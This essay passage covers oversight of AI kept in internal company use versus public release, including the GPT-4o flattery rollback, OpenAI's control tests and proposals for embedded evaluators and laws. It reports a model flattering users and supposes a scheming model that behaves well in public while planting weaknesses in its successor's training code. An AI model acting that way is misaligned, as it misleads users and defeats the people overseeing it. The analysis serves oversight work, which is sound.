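Company staff had some models before the public did, but there is no evidence that public objections caused the delay. Companies also have their own reason to keep a strong research model private, since doing so helps them stay ahead of rivals.

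### What users notice and what only logs show

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and they posted examples online. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that its usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

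This case clearly shows the benefit of visibility, because people outside OpenAI found a fault that the company had missed and pressed it to act. But users had also helped cause the fault, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on their thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of flattery.

A rare fault is easier to miss when an AI system has few users. A fault that appears in one conversation out of 100,000 would come up about once every five days among 2,000 employees who each have ten conversations a day, and the employee who sees it may ignore it. With 50 million members of the public each having one conversation a day, it would come up 500 times a day, and somebody would probably post a screenshot.

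Public users, however, see only their own conversations. They cannot tell whether a model inserted a weakness into the code that trains its successor, or whether staff use a version without safeguards. A scheming model would behave well in public chats as long as that served its purpose. The evidence would be in the company's records of what the model did, including which files it changed and which other systems it used.

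OpenAI tested new controls by replaying a small set of internal environments in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions, IT Brief New Zealand reports. OpenAI says that with the new controls it caught far more of those actions than before, and that failures in real use had helped it build better tests. Outsiders can't check the replay results as they could a screenshot of a failure in real use.

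Some faults could appear in either public or internal AI systems. Stix and colleagues mention reports from 2025 that the system prompt of Grok 3, a public chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction became news because the chatbot was public. A similar instruction in an internal research system might influence more important work, and only a few employees would be able to discover it.

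### Could backlash slow AI down instead?

Some people who fear advanced AI hope that public anger will slow AI development everywhere, including inside the companies that build it, rather than push AI into less visible roles.

If friends and relatives came to see AI research as shameful, some researchers could leave for other well-paid software jobs, and investors who already avoid tobacco or weapons might avoid AI too. Employees are also more likely to expose a danger when they expect the public to support them, and reporters are more likely to pursue the story when the public is hostile to AI. In the early 1900s, American journalists who attacked the monopolies drew on public anger and added to it, which helped President Theodore Roosevelt act against the trusts.

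Companies under pressure also make promises. Oil companies' green advertising changed little by itself, but campaigners and shareholders could then hold the companies to their claims. Public opposition is usually better at blocking things than at creating them, so it could slow AI through many small local obstacles even without a national law.

These mechanisms differ in how much they affect AI used inside companies. Losing researchers would slow internal work directly. So would losing computing power, which makes opposition to data centres the best evidence for this view. Whistleblowers may be outsiders' only source of information about a hidden system. California's law gives safety staff at AI companies some protection and requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. A local ban on facial recognition does not restrict the use of a model to help train another model.

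The main weakness of this hope is that people tend to get angry about what they can see, such as lost jobs, sexual chatbots and fake videos, so a company could drop an offensive product and continue its research. Internal AI is also profitable and hard for outsiders to detect, unlike many activities that societies have successfully stigmatised. Some supporters of the strategy acknowledge that it could lead companies to work in secret.

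Opposition to data centres might unintentionally push AI into internal use. If it made computing power scarce, a company would have to divide what it had between its customers and its own researchers, and it might favour the researchers if it were racing competitors. No one has documented this happening.

Backlash can also strengthen regulators, but what they gain depends on the resulting law. A law that covers only released products gives a company another reason to delay release without giving it any reason to limit internal use. If the same public pressure led to a law on internal use, outsiders would gain power over that use, which they now mostly lack.

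### Oversight that does not wait for release

Several proposals from 2026 would let outsiders examine a model before it is released to the public, or even if it never is. Amodei wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could see internal uses that customers never see. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, compared with 14 days in Anthropic's own experiment.

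Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He also wants US states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about state laws but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence while urging caution.

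Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement increases the power to inspect, but it has the same limit as HireVue's audit, because the company invited its own examiners. OpenAI can presumably stop inviting them, since no law requires the arrangement.

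OpenAI has also changed its internal procedures. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, already required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

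A review before staff can use a model happens when the AI Futures Project thinks intervention matters most. But OpenAI itself decides whether the model passes. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders could reject their safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make some of this compulsory. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement alone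 would not cover the months of internal use before approval.

Kwon and Casper suggest defining the duty by what a system does. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would find this hard to verify. An alternative is to set a limit on the total computing power a model uses in operation, which is easier to measure but may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a description of each system's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins and share it with selected government agencies.

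The AI Futures Project post is more radical. If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the post favours releasing it to the public before the company uses it for that research. The public would then encounter the model while the stakes were lower, and users could find its faults before it influenced a successor. However, the company would have less experience of the model's behaviour at release, and criminals would get access as early as everyone else.

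All of these arrangements need a standard for what counts as safe enough. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a search through company frameworks, research on safety cases and the European code. The search found numerical thresholds for how capable a model must be before a company has to act, but none for how good the safeguards must then be. An evaluator inside the company could report exactly which safeguards it has and still have no agreed basis for calling them too weak.
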